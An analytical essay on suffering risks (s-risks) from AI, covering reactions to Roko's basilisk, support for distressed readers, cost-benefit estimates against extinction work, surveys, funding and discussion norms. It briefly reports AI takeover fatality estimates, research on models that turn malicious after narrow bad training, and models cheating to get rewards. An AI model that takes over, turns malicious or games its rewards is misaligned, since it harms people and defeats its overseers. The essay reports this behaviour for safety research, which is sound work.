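A ban also suggests to readers that the idea is dangerous. One LessWrong user guessed that fewer than ten people there believed in the basilisk, but that more avoided it just in case because of Yudkowsky's reaction. A reader who trusted Yudkowsky could easily have reasoned that way. Limiting repeated posts by the same user is much milder, and could break the cycle of questions and loopholes, provided that a moderator also writes to the person privately.

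Taylor put a content warning at the top of her essay. Such warnings do little to soften people's reactions, and they rely on readers being able to turn back, which may be hardest for someone who feels compelled to check whether they are in danger. Plain writing probably helps more, since vivid depictions of hell disturbed Taylor and several other readers, and an author can explain how an s-risk might arise without such depictions.

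A prepared answer saves volunteers from repeating themselves and gives every worried reader the same considered reply, but its wording matters. Arnold's page relies on a long 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky gives good reasons why the basilisk doesn't work. He also says that experts should never explain such things, and that there are other obstacles he isn't discussing in case the reasoning has a flaw. These remarks give an anxious reader a reason to keep worrying. A better page would give the main reasons once, note that some theoretical questions are open, say plainly that reading further is unlikely to bring relief, and explain where to get help.

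Arnold's most practical suggestion was a script for asking a friend to take the worry seriously for a couple of hours, over one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. The limit reassures the friend that the conversations will end, and it stops the distressed person from using them to seek reassurance indefinitely. One commenter said that aiming to move on is a way of not taking the question seriously. The commenter thought this was often the right thing to do, but expected anxious readers to resent it. Arnold also doubted that people should be encouraged to work on the theory of acausal trade while they were still distressed. He compared it to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning, which may sometimes be a good idea, but probably not until the urge has weakened.

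Professional care is the best-supported response to persistent or severe distress. Arnold guessed that more than 30% of people who had been anxious about acausal extortion for over a month had symptoms of depression or anxiety that called for medical help. One obstacle is that readers expect a therapist to find the fear ridiculous or not understand it. A commenter pointed out that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it.

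Referral also has drawbacks. Taylor dreaded being sent to hospital against her will, and wrote that once there she mainly learned to comply. Even so, she later called her friends' decision to send her reasonable. Someone who hasn't slept for days, has lost touch with reality or is thinking about suicide needs urgent medical help, and a better argument can't replace it. One commenter compared briefly talking a psychotic person back to reality to giving painkillers for a heart attack, which is kind but doesn't treat the illness.

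### From cases to rates and causes

These accounts show that ideas about worst-case outcomes can be part of severe distress. The distress can be a slow cycle of questions that no answer satisfies or, much more rarely, a delusion that one is to blame for the catastrophe. The accounts are poor evidence of how often either happens. Arnold's figure of one user a month counts only those who posted on LessWrong, and nobody knows how many others read about the same ideas and said nothing, either because they were fine or because they were too frightened.

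Taylor roughly compared the rate of psychotic breaks at MIRI with the rate in the general population. About 3% of people have a psychotic break at some point in their lives, so if at least three former employees had one, as she believed, MIRI would need to have employed 100 people to match the general rate. This comparison is too generous to MIRI, because 3% is a lifetime risk and these cases happened within a few years. If a tenth of the lifetime risk fell in those years, the expected number of cases among 100 employees would be only 0.3.

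But an excess of cases wouldn't show that MIRI had caused them. A commenter suggested that MIRI and the community around it attract people who are already more prone to mental illness, since autism and ADHD also seem to be more common there and MIRI presumably didn't cause those. Three cases is a very small number, and Taylor started counting because she already knew of some. She said her main claim was not that MIRI was especially likely to cause psychosis.

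CFAR has figures with something closer to a control group. One of its organisers knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after its longer workshops, which about 1,800 people had attended, and of one among people who had been accepted and had committed to coming but hadn't yet attended. The second group had presumably been drawn to CFAR for similar reasons, so it is a much better comparison than the general public. This is the right method, but we can learn almost nothing from a difference between two cases and one, and CFAR's workshops were not about s-risks.

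LessWrong's moderators could use something similar to find out what helps. They could send every frightened user the same prepared answer, also offer half of them a conversation and help finding a therapist, and ask everyone six months later how they were. At one new case a month, it would take more than four years to reach 50 people, so several forums would need to take part.

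## Estimates and budgets: how the field weighs suffering against extinction

In a comment on a 2017 LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk on s-risks, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a rough guess that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction risks, and that the available work on them was perhaps 10 times less effective. Anyone who ranks the two risks has to make assumptions about both how likely they are and how effective the work on them is.

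Christiano was replying to a user called cousin_it, who had just argued that people should focus on s-risks because an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction and wasn't a million times less likely. Christiano agreed that a ratio of a million to one would settle the question but didn't accept that ratio.

### The break-even point

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and, following Christiano, a 0.1% chance of causing vast suffering (an s-risk). Suppose also that a large grant could remove either 1% of the extinction risk, which is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.1% of the s-risk, which is 0.0001 percentage points. The grant would then reduce extinction risk by 1,000 times as much, so spending it on s-risks would do more good only if vast suffering is more than 1,000 times worse than extinction.

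In symbols, let B be how many times worse the suffering is, P how many times less likely it is, and E how many times less effective the work is. S-risk work wins if B > P × E. The threshold moves tenfold with each tenfold change in P or E:

| | Work equally effective | 10 times less effective | 100 times less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-risks 10 times less likely | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 times less likely | 100 | **1,000** | 10,000 |
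| 1,000 times less likely | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If s-risks are half as likely as extinction, which is closer to Daniel's view, and Christiano is right about effectiveness, the threshold is only 20.

Effectiveness is just as disputable. The best intervention Christiano could think of was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, which he thought was much less urgent than alignment. Another LessWrong user later argued that work on s-risks from AI was more tractable than alignment. If so, the threshold would fall below 100 even if s-risks are as unlikely as Christiano thought.

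People also mean different things by "s-risk". Christiano argued that even someone who cares only about suffering should worry only about optimized suffering, which an agent produces on purpose and as efficiently as it can. He thought conflict was the only plausible route to it among the scenarios in Daniel's talk. On a broader definition that includes suffering as a side effect, s-risks are more likely but typically less severe. P and B therefore have to describe the same outcome. Taking the probability from the broad definition and the severity from the narrow one exaggerates the case for s-risk work.

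The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, argues that vast suffering could come about in many separate ways, so the chance of at least one is much higher than the chance of any particular one. With ten independent routes at 1% each, for example, the total is 9.6%. But the routes may not be independent, since several require digital minds that can suffer. Extinction also has many possible causes, so the same reasoning raises both probabilities and may not change P much.

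### How many times worse?

For a classical utilitarian, extinction destroys a good future of value G. Vast suffering destroys that future too and adds suffering of size S, so B = 1 + S/G. If the same resources can produce as much happiness as suffering, B is 2, which is below every threshold in the table. B reaches 1,000 only if the suffering is 999 times as large as the lost happiness. Someone with the strictest suffering-focused view gives the lost happiness no weight, so B has no upper limit and Christiano's figures hardly matter.

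For everyone in between, much depends on whether suffering is easier to produce than happiness. cousin_it thought suffering was easier to produce, because pain is only a state of mind, while human values also seem to concern the outside world, and suggested that one hellscape might balance out a hundred good universes. That makes B about 101, which is just enough if one of Christiano's two figures is ten times too high, but not if both are right.

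Carl Shulman replied that torture is easier to produce than bliss today because of how animals evolved. Animals look for shortcuts to pleasure, so they evolved to find those shortcuts unrewarding. Play becomes boring, for example, and food is less pleasant on a full stomach. No animal looks for ways to maximise its own pain, so there was less selection pressure to limit pain in the same way. Shulman thought that engineers with fine control over a nervous system, or a digital version of one, could make pleasures intense enough to match the worst pains. cousin_it doubted that people today would want to give the universe to minds rebuilt in this way.

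Christiano put the chance that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones at more than 25%, and warned against averaging ratios when using a number like this. Suppose the suffering is worth −1,000,000 in any case. There is a 75% chance that the best possible future is worth only 1, and a 25% chance that it is worth 1,000,000:

| | Happiness is hard to produce (75%) | Happiness is as easy as suffering (25%) | Average |
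|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from extinction | 1 | 1,000,000 | About 250,000 |
| Loss from vast suffering | 1,000,001 | 2,000,000 | About 1,250,000 |
| How many times worse | 1,000,001 | 2 | 5, or 750,001 |

A decision should depend on the average losses, which differ by a factor of only 5, because nearly all of the expected loss from extinction comes from the case in which the future could have been extremely good. Christiano was therefore right to call the average of the two ratios irrelevant, even though, at about 750,000, it makes s-risk work look overwhelmingly important.

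Despite his warning, B can still be large, at about 750,000, if happiness is worth 1 in both cases and the uncertainty is about how bad suffering can get. The result depends on which side of the comparison we are unsure about. When the uncertainty is between moral theories, there is no agreed scale for comparing their units.

### Surveys that put the outcomes together

A survey could replace Christiano's guess for P if it asked separately about extinction and worse outcomes. The best-known surveys combine them. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares adapted this wording for their audience. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a study from November 2026, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. The models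 learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

Other surveys use even broader categories. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports how researchers in 2022 divided their probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". For Bensinger's 2021 *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, people working on long-term AI issues estimated the chance that problems with AI would leave the future with drastically less value than it could have had. That description would cover both an empty universe and one full of misery.

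| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| People working on long-term AI issues, 2021 | Drastic loss of future value | Medians of 20% and 30% for two causes |
| 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
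| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | About 10% |

These totals limit how likely the respondents can think worst-case outcomes are, but they provide very little information about P. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%, but one means 9.9% for extinction and 0.1% for something worse, while the other means 5% for each. If s-risk work is ten times less effective, the break-even point is 990 for the first researcher and 10 for the second.

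Some respondents noticed the problem. One person at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was more detailed, asking 75 researchers to divide the probability of catastrophe among five scenarios and "other". But it was designed to find out what they thought would go wrong, not what life would be like for any survivors.

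In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt separated takeover, death and extinction. If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of living people to die and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, mostly agreed and put the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35%. Combining the 25% and 35% figures gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction and a 26% chance of one that leaves survivors. The 26% figure isn't an estimate of s-risk, because the survivors might be comfortable, miserable or few.

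Forecasters disagree widely even about extinction. In a tournament of experts and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero. A risk 100 times less likely than extinction could therefore be anything from one in 100 million to about one in 270. That range matters a great deal to a donor choosing between s-risks and malaria, but it doesn't affect the comparison with extinction work, which depends only on the ratio between the two risks.

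### Where people would put the next dollar

The most direct recent measure of priorities is a July 2026 poll by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether s-risk work in AI was more important at the margin than work on existential risk. The question came with a note that it was about the next dollar, not which area mattered more overall.

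CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports an average answer of −1.2 on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). A panel of 14 researchers averaged +1.2 and was more divided on this question than on any other. But CaML had chosen a panel with an unusual interest in suffering. One commenter said that about half of its members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or astronomical suffering, or were otherwise unusually focused on suffering, and that this is far from true of alignment researchers in general.

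On average, the forum's respondents mildly favoured spending the next dollar on reducing existential risk rather than s-risks. This is informative because very little money goes to s-risks. If the first few grants in a small field do the most good, even someone who thinks extinction matters more overall could easily favour s-risks for the next dollar. Some respondents may have chosen a middle value because they were unsure, which would pull the average towards zero.

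Low expectations of s-risk research may explain part of this. Only 3 of 73 respondents agreed that it was making good progress and on track, and the average answer was −2.0. The panel also disagreed with that statement, although it favoured s-risk work. In the written answers, people complained of poor feedback and few workable research directions. Both complaints, if correct, are reasons to think that E in the break-even formula is high.

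The comments also show that a person's probability estimates and values can favor different priorities. One person thought s-risks unlikely because they found it hard to imagine a plausible future without at least 100 luxurious societies for every simulated hell. Another wasn't sure that a future in which we survive would be good on balance, which is a reason to care about s-risks, but would still rather focus on everyone surviving. The difference between these opinions isn't visible in the average of −1.2.

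Pollsters may avoid s-risks partly because such risks are hard to fit on a scale. After an earlier round of polls, the organisers conceded in the comments on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026) that s-risks "do break the scale" and that they had found no simple way to deal with this.

### Money and staff

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the easiest s-risk organisation to compare with the rest of the field, because it has to file accounts. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's own records. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry shows how much it has grown and that its income has recently fallen:

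| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3.38m | £3.04m | £2.31m |
| Spending | £1.72m | £2.01m | £2.36m |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Budget 2024* sets out two plans, one for £2.26 million and one for £2.97 million. The 2024 spending was near the lower figure. Salaries made up more than half of each plan. Neither plan includes the CLR Fund, which makes grants to other people.

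CLR spent about $3 million at 2024 exchange rates. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's figures, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. CLR's spending was equal to between 2% and 3% of that total. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so CLR's share of all AI safety spending must be smaller. Adding the Center for Reducing Suffering and independent researchers would raise the share for s-risks as a whole.

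Staff numbers are less certain. The 2025 count of about 1,100 people at AI safety organisations listed five at CLR, while the Charity Commission gives 17 employees for 2024. Five would be less than 0.5% of the field, and 17 about 1.5%. Some of the 17 presumably ran events or did administration, and CLR lost staff in 2024 and 2025. The count's other figures are also rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10.

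The share also depends on which work counts as s-risk work. The same count includes 11 people working on alignment between multiple AI systems and two working on the risk that bad values or institutions become permanent. Conflict between AIs and permanent dictatorship are two of the main routes to vast suffering. Adding these 13 people to CLR's 17 raises the share to about 2.7%, although not all of them would say they work on s-risks.

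Fundraising shows the same problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for work that included preventing AI-enabled coups and studying digital rights. The two appeals cover different periods and kinds of growth, so they don't show how large the organisations are. But a donor worried about cruel dictators or mistreated digital minds could reasonably give to Forethought, and nobody would record the gift as s-risk funding.

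People at the 2026 summit wanted more of this sort of work. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average rating was +0.78 for resources to prevent people from using AI to seize power and −0.14 for resources to prevent misaligned AI takeover. Commenters pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and that widely read memos for the event had promoted work on human power seizures, so the result may be weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

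A share of 2% or 3% isn't obviously too small. A donor who accepted Christiano's figures and thought vast suffering was 100 times worse than extinction would give the next dollar to preventing extinction, because 100 is well below 1,000. A donor with the same values who thought s-risks were half as likely as extinction would give it to preventing s-risks instead.

### Attention in public writing

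Public writing about AI risk often combines extinction with other very bad outcomes, as the surveys do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects experts' estimates of "p(doom)", which it defines as the probability of extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes".

Soares has also expressed a view that his best-known work doesn't emphasise. Replying on Twitter to arguments that a misaligned AI might spare some people, he wrote that a rogue superintelligence would at best reduce humanity to something like zoo animals. He argued that an AI with a weak preference about humans would probably have a distorted one, and that if it did want existing people, the result "probably wouldn't be pretty". That is close to a worst-case outcome, though Soares offered it as a reason not to count on survival.

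A priority list can include s-risks without giving them much attention. According to the EA Forum's *S-risk* page, 80,000 Hours rated them a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that they might rank among the top global problems if people examined them more thoroughly. The rating was favourable, but it did not place s-risks among the problems already at the top of the list.

Anyone counting mentions of s-risks in a fixed set of texts, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 80,000 Hours profiles and the leading laboratories' safety frameworks, would have to look for more than the term itself, because a chapter on permanent dictatorship may cover an important route to vast suffering without using it. The term may also appear in a glossary entry that doesn't discuss prevention. Counting pages on causes and remedies would be better, though there would still be less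 reason to discuss either extinction or s-risks in an official report on present dangers than in a book about superintelligence.

Such a count would also miss what writers chose to leave out. One LessWrong essay divides AI doom into seven layers and discusses several of them at great length. The last is torture by AI, which the essayist declines to analyse in detail because spreading such ideas could make everything worse. In a page count, this would look like low interest in the subject, even though the essayist took it seriously enough to hold back.

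People's memories are an even less reliable guide to how much attention s-risks have received. In the 2017 thread, Kaj Sotala couldn't recall LessWrong ever treating s-risks as a particularly plausible category, apart from arguments about the basilisk. Another user thought they had been conventional wisdom there all along, and Wei Dai pointed to discussions from 2012. cousin_it had taken part in earlier discussions but said the idea hadn't really sunk in until Daniel's talk.

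### Unpublished work and work that reduces both risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) funds research it has not published, so counting papers would underestimate its work. In 2025, this research included experiments on whether training AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. CLR also described an internal "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade, but released only summaries of parts of it. Budget figures include this work but do not measure its quality.

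Much of CLR's published work resembles ordinary alignment research. Its staff helped discover that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious more generally. They also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked. Anthropic found that the technique also helps with models that cheat to get rewards. Any money Anthropic spends on such research counts as alignment spending, although CLR considers malicious AI personas especially worrying for s-risks.

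This overlap could be larger than the whole dedicated budget. If a tenth of the philanthropic money for AI safety pays for work that also reduces s-risks, that comes to $11 million to $13 million a year, around four times what CLR spends. Nobody seems to have measured the fraction, and it could be well above or below a tenth.

Some alignment work might increase s-risks. cousin_it compared possible AIs to a flat plain where everyone dies, with a high peak for an AI that gets human values right and a deep pit around the peak for those that get them almost right. Research that moves us from the plain towards the peak could then leave us in the pit. Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote an early article on s-risks, thought most of the pit would contain accidental suffering, far less intense than what an AI could produce on purpose. Another user objected that the opposite of a good outcome isn't close to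 it, and that a near miss is more like getting strawberry ice cream when you wanted chocolate. The objection holds for small errors in what an AI values, but not for a reversed sign like the one in OpenAI's 2019 experiment.

Work to prevent extinction also affects s-risks, because only a civilisation that survives can cause suffering on a cosmic scale or suffer from threats by others. Christiano thought that anyone concerned only with suffering had to ask whether survival made things better or worse on balance. Wei Dai thought it was much too early to answer, and preferred to keep civilisation going until people understood ethics and decision theory better, since a wiser civilisation could still act on whatever it learned. On this view, part of the money spent on preventing extinction also gives people time to work out how to prevent vast suffering.

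## Causal tests: did the norms change how the field weighs these outcomes?

The field's low spending on s-risks could result from norms against discussion or from researchers' honest judgment. To tell the two apart, we need evidence that would look different in each case.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Drescher (2023), in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, asked why so few people in effective altruism and AI safety made s-risks a priority, and posted some possible answers for readers to vote on. The subject might be too sad, too unlikely, too unpopular or too little known. People might think it concerned only negative utilitarians, or fear that open discussion would encourage someone to destroy the world. Commenters added more, such as the lack of a clear career path. With a few additions from other discussions, the main candidates predict different things:

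| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | Writing increases when a rule ends, and people say more in private than in public |
| Ridicule | Avoidance outlasts the rule and is worst for ideas that resemble the basilisk |
| Low probability | Researchers give low estimates even in anonymous surveys |
| Few useful projects | Interest rises when someone publishes a research agenda, and people leave for lack of work |
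| Moral views | People with the same forecasts set different priorities |
| Strangeness | Dictators get more attention than simulated minds |
| Unpleasantness | People avoid even dry writing about s-risks, and other horrible subjects too |
| Overlap | People treat s-risks as part of AI safety until the field is big enough to specialise |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some could themselves be results of the norms. One commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* didn't think more about s-risks because they saw no realistic scenario in which an AI would be motivated to cause suffering, and asked for short write-ups. This seems to fit the low-probability explanation, but if people who have worked out such scenarios keep them private, the commenter's low estimate is partly an effect of their silence. In the same discussion, Drescher told a 16-year-old who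 found the published essays too difficult that the most convincing arguments would generally come from one-to-one conversations with people at CLR and similar organisations, contacts that most readers don't have.

Suppose 60 of 100 researchers ignore s-risks because they think them improbable, but 20 of those 60 would change their minds if they heard arguments that others keep private because of the norms. All 60 would sincerely say in a survey that no norm had influenced them, even though the norms would explain why a third of them ignore s-risks.

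### What people said about their own reasons

In the 2017 LessWrong thread about Daniel's talk, Kaj Sotala recalled the reaction to the basilisk as "Let's Never Talk About This Again", except among people who kept bringing it up to complain about how Yudkowsky had handled it. Sotala never saw anyone conclude that the basilisk belonged to an important category of risk that deserved its own research. The user who remembered s-risks as conventional wisdom could also be right, because people there could have assumed that AI might produce terrible outcomes without treating those outcomes as a separate subject.

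The 2012 discussions that Wei Dai pointed to took place in the middle of the ban, so it can't have stopped people from mentioning s-risks altogether. In one exchange, from when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, a user argued that trying to build a good AI might raise the risk of something worse than extinction. Another user hoped that the institute or somebody like Wei Dai would develop the argument. The obstacle seems to have been a lack of people to write about the subject rather than fear of the moderators.

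The ban did restrict what people said about subjects close to the basilisk. One user wanted to discuss "rescue simulations", in which a kind AI simulates people from the past to spare them suffering. The idea had come up under Roko's deleted post, and the user clearly censored themselves by leaving out the context, because they respected Yudkowsky's right to stop that discussion. The self-censorship was narrow, since they still shared what they called "another disturbing thought" about the same idea.

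The user cousin_it, who had been struck by Daniel's talk, blamed an error of reasoning. They had assumed it was fine not to worry about s-risks because s-risks were much less likely than extinction. They still believed s-risks were much less likely, but no longer thought this made it fine to ignore them. Wei Dai had not treated s-risks separately for a different reason: preventing astronomical suffering would probably require a well-designed AI anyway, so the work wasn't very different from other work on existential risk. Now that the community was larger, Wei Dai thought it might make sense to split off some of the work.

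At least one person reports avoiding s-risks because the subject is unpleasant. This commenter on Drescher's post described a deep psychological trauma related to pain and wrote, "The fear is what keeps me away." They guessed that a few alignment researchers might avoid the subject for similar reasons. In response to the general worry about sadness, Drescher wrote that s-risk research mostly consists of writing papers and game-theory simulations, which makes it easy to shut out thoughts of suffering. That may be true once someone has started, but the name alone may put off a person who is afraid of the subject.

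Another participant said that research with game-theory simulations "seems very dangerous", especially if it involves publishing papers and code, and warned against doing it unilaterally. Drescher agreed. Another reader asked for an explanation or a link, and seems not to have got one. This is probably the best example of how a discussion norm could turn researchers away without any ban. A newcomer learns that the obvious way to contribute might do harm, but can't find out why or judge whether it is true.

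This evidence comes from a few dozen volunteers explaining their own motives, in some cases years later. People are not very reliable about why they didn't do something, and anyone thoroughly put off the subject would not have joined a thread about it. The testimony does show that the ban was not the only influence, since cousin_it and Wei Dai gave other explanations.

### Prohibition and ridicule

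People often conflate Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the basilisk with the ridicule it drew from outsiders. Moderators can lift a ban, which applies only on their site, but they can't end ridicule, which can affect anyone with a reputation to protect, wherever they write.

In the 2016 survey of LessWrong users, months after the ban had ended, one respondent complained that "a tendency to hyperfocus on the ridiculousness of Roko's Basilisk" had stopped most people, inside and outside the site, from thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade. Few other respondents seem to have shared this concern. When the organiser sorted their complaints about the site's philosophy in its best years, 20 were about narrow scholarship and 16 about arrogance, and the basilisk wasn't among the top answers.

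The jokes lasted, and a reply in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022) gives one user's sarcastic history of how. The user wrote that RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found the basilisk and put it in their articles, and that someone had asked about it roughly once a year since then.

If ridicule was the main deterrent, ideas that resemble the basilisk should have done worse than other s-risk topics. LessWrong's page *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* lists 63 posts with scores based on readers' votes. Three have titles that mention acausal trade or play on Roko's name, and they scored 12, 1 and 1. A post about making AIs less spiteful scored 118, and the preface to CLR's research agenda on conflict between AIs scored 62. This fits the ridicule explanation, but three posts are a very small sample, and they may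 have scored low because they were bad.

The ban is also partly responsible for any research lost to ridicule, because it kept LessWrong users from saying publicly that they didn't believe in the basilisk. How responsible it is depends on whether people would have mocked Roko's post anyway, and a story about an AI that tortures people for not donating seems likely to attract some mockery.

### Did s-risk writing grow after the ban?

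If the ban had been holding back writing about s-risks in general, LessWrong should have seen more of it soon after October 2015, when the ban ended. The EA Forum makes a useful comparison because the ban never applied there. These are the posts that each site lists under the s-risk tag:

| Date of post | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016–2018 | 5 | 6 |
| 2019–2021 | 13 | 16 |
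| 2022–2024 | 19 | 73 |
| 2025 to spring 2026 | 25 | 49 |

Writing on LessWrong increased after the ban was lifted, but not quickly, and it increased about as much on the EA Forum, where no ban had ended. LessWrong did not pull ahead in 2016 or 2017, as it should have if lifting the ban had released a backlog of ideas, and it fell far behind the EA Forum after 2021.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The lists leave out older posts that nobody tagged, including the 2012 discussions that Wei Dai mentioned. Many people use both sites, so a habit of avoiding the subject could have spread from one to the other. We would also need to know each site's total number of posts, since a growing site will have more posts about nearly everything. Some of the recent growth isn't very meaningful. Of LessWrong's last 25 posts, four are different versions of a question about whether extreme pain destroys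 consciousness, and another four advertise fellowships or a fundraiser.

The timing was also bad for a test. When the 2016 survey went out, LessWrong was nearly inactive, and 85% of respondents had not commented there in the past year. For a possible successor to the site, 31% wanted less focus on AI and 13% wanted more. Even if the ban had been suppressing some interest in s-risks, we might see no increase after it ended because so few people were writing about anything.

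Much else changed in those years. The Foundational Research Institute was founded in 2013, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made AI risk more respectable in 2014, and the name "s-risk" arrived in 2016. Two posts, both made after the ban had ended, suggest that how people presented the idea mattered more than the ban. In October 2016 somebody posted on LessWrong the institute's article introducing s-risks, and it drew four comments. Eight months later Sotala posted Daniel's talk, which had similar content, and it drew 106. One user thought that the catchy name in the talk's title had helped, and that earlier writing had hidden the idea behind odd words such as "computronium".

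Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 article, was concerned that it had not got its point across, and gave another reason for the failure. The article was deliberately balanced and set out several moral perspectives, so it didn't make any very strong claims. The balance was sincere, since Gloor was confident that s-risks should come first only for people who care far more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness. But the example suggests that the foundation may have made it harder to get its point across in 2019, when it asked everyone who wrote on the subject to be balanced.

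Those guidelines did not stop s-risk writing from growing. The EA Forum lists one post from 2019, five from 2020, ten from 2021 and 21 from 2022, and CLR or its predecessor had agreed to follow the guidelines throughout those years. The number might have risen faster without them, but they mainly addressed how people wrote. Posts that took a practical approach did well. One about reducing long-term risks from malevolent people scored 353, and the announcement of a book on s-risks scored 294, while "Highest priority threat: infinite torture" scored −39. These scores fit the guidelines, but readers with no particular norm in mind might also have preferred a careful post to a lurid one.

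### Extinction is frightening too

People in AI safety talk about human extinction constantly, so fear of a subject can't be enough to silence them. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a time when more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development and famous researchers were travelling the world to warn of extinction. The host thought the public had since moved on to using AI for work and for planning children's birthday parties. If so, interest in a terrible outcome can fade without any norm against discussing it.

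Discussing extinction also raises the worry that it will give AIs bad ideas. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers, so AIs don't get any bad ideas?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that worry, arguing that if an AI becomes dangerous because people on the internet worry that it might be, nobody should be building it. Yudkowsky, who banned discussion of the basilisk, co-wrote the book. The two positions are consistent if warnings about extinction help people and discussing the basilisk can't. But by that reasoning, most s-risks should be open to discussion too, since people can do something about a future dictator or the treatment of digital minds.

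Researchers who can think calmly about extinction may still find s-risks harder to bear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people in AI safety are unusually able to face reminders of death and stay effective. That would be unsurprising, since people who couldn't would have chosen other work. But being able to face death doesn't mean they can think as calmly about endless torture. The commenter with pain-related trauma, for example, might have no trouble reading about extinction.

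Extinction had other advantages. It is easier to explain, most researchers think it more likely, and well-known scientists were willing to sign warnings about it. In *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, Miller (2025) argued that campaigners should nevertheless talk more about suffering, because leaders have grown used to hearing that something might kill everyone. Miller added that medieval nobles paid for cathedrals and went on crusades to escape hell. A commenter replied that s-risks were even more speculative than extinction, and that comparing them to hell would make them easier to dismiss as religious prophecy in scientific language. This objection is the strangeness explanation, which would apply even if every forum had always welcomed the subject.

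Miller's own essay shows why people might react that way. It moves from factory farming to the idea that anyone who believes in a multiverse should expect to survive an AI takeover in some branch of it, probably in misery. A politician interested in the first part could easily have stopped reading by the second.

### What secrecy did to biosecurity

People working to prevent engineered pandemics have much stronger reasons for secrecy, and some say it has made their reasoning worse. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that even senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to share, and find it hard to correct a junior colleague without spreading the information. Newcomers therefore defer to them without understanding why. A researcher who commented on a draft said that many newcomers fixate on a few approved ideas, and had lost count of how often people asked whether they would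 be working on protective equipment or ultraviolet light.

The post gave an example of how this affects decisions. Buying powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so the annual cost is $8 billion. If the respirators were certain to prevent a particular kind of catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year, preventing one would cost $800 billion on average. If the chance were 0.01%, it would cost $80 trillion. The arguments for one probability over the other involve details of how an attack might work, which experts are reluctant to publish. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the respirators are worth buying, or compare the danger with that from AI.

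A biosecurity grantmaker replied that information hazards were only one reason for the field's lack of openness. Publishing also takes time, and organisations worry about public relations and about upsetting future donors. The grantmaker thought those other obstacles would be easier to overcome. S-risk research probably also goes unpublished for reasons besides information hazards, since CLR has said that much of its unpublished research was just unfinished.

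Secrecy can make risks hard to compare, but it doesn't necessarily make them look small. Effective altruists treat biosecurity as one of their main priorities even though there is much they can't say about it. One reason may be that everybody knows pandemics happen, so donors can believe in the danger without seeing the details. S-risks have no such precedent, so a donor who hears that the best arguments are private has much less evidence to judge by. Secrecy may therefore weaken the case for s-risks more than the case for biosecurity.

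### Do people avoid frightening information or act on it?

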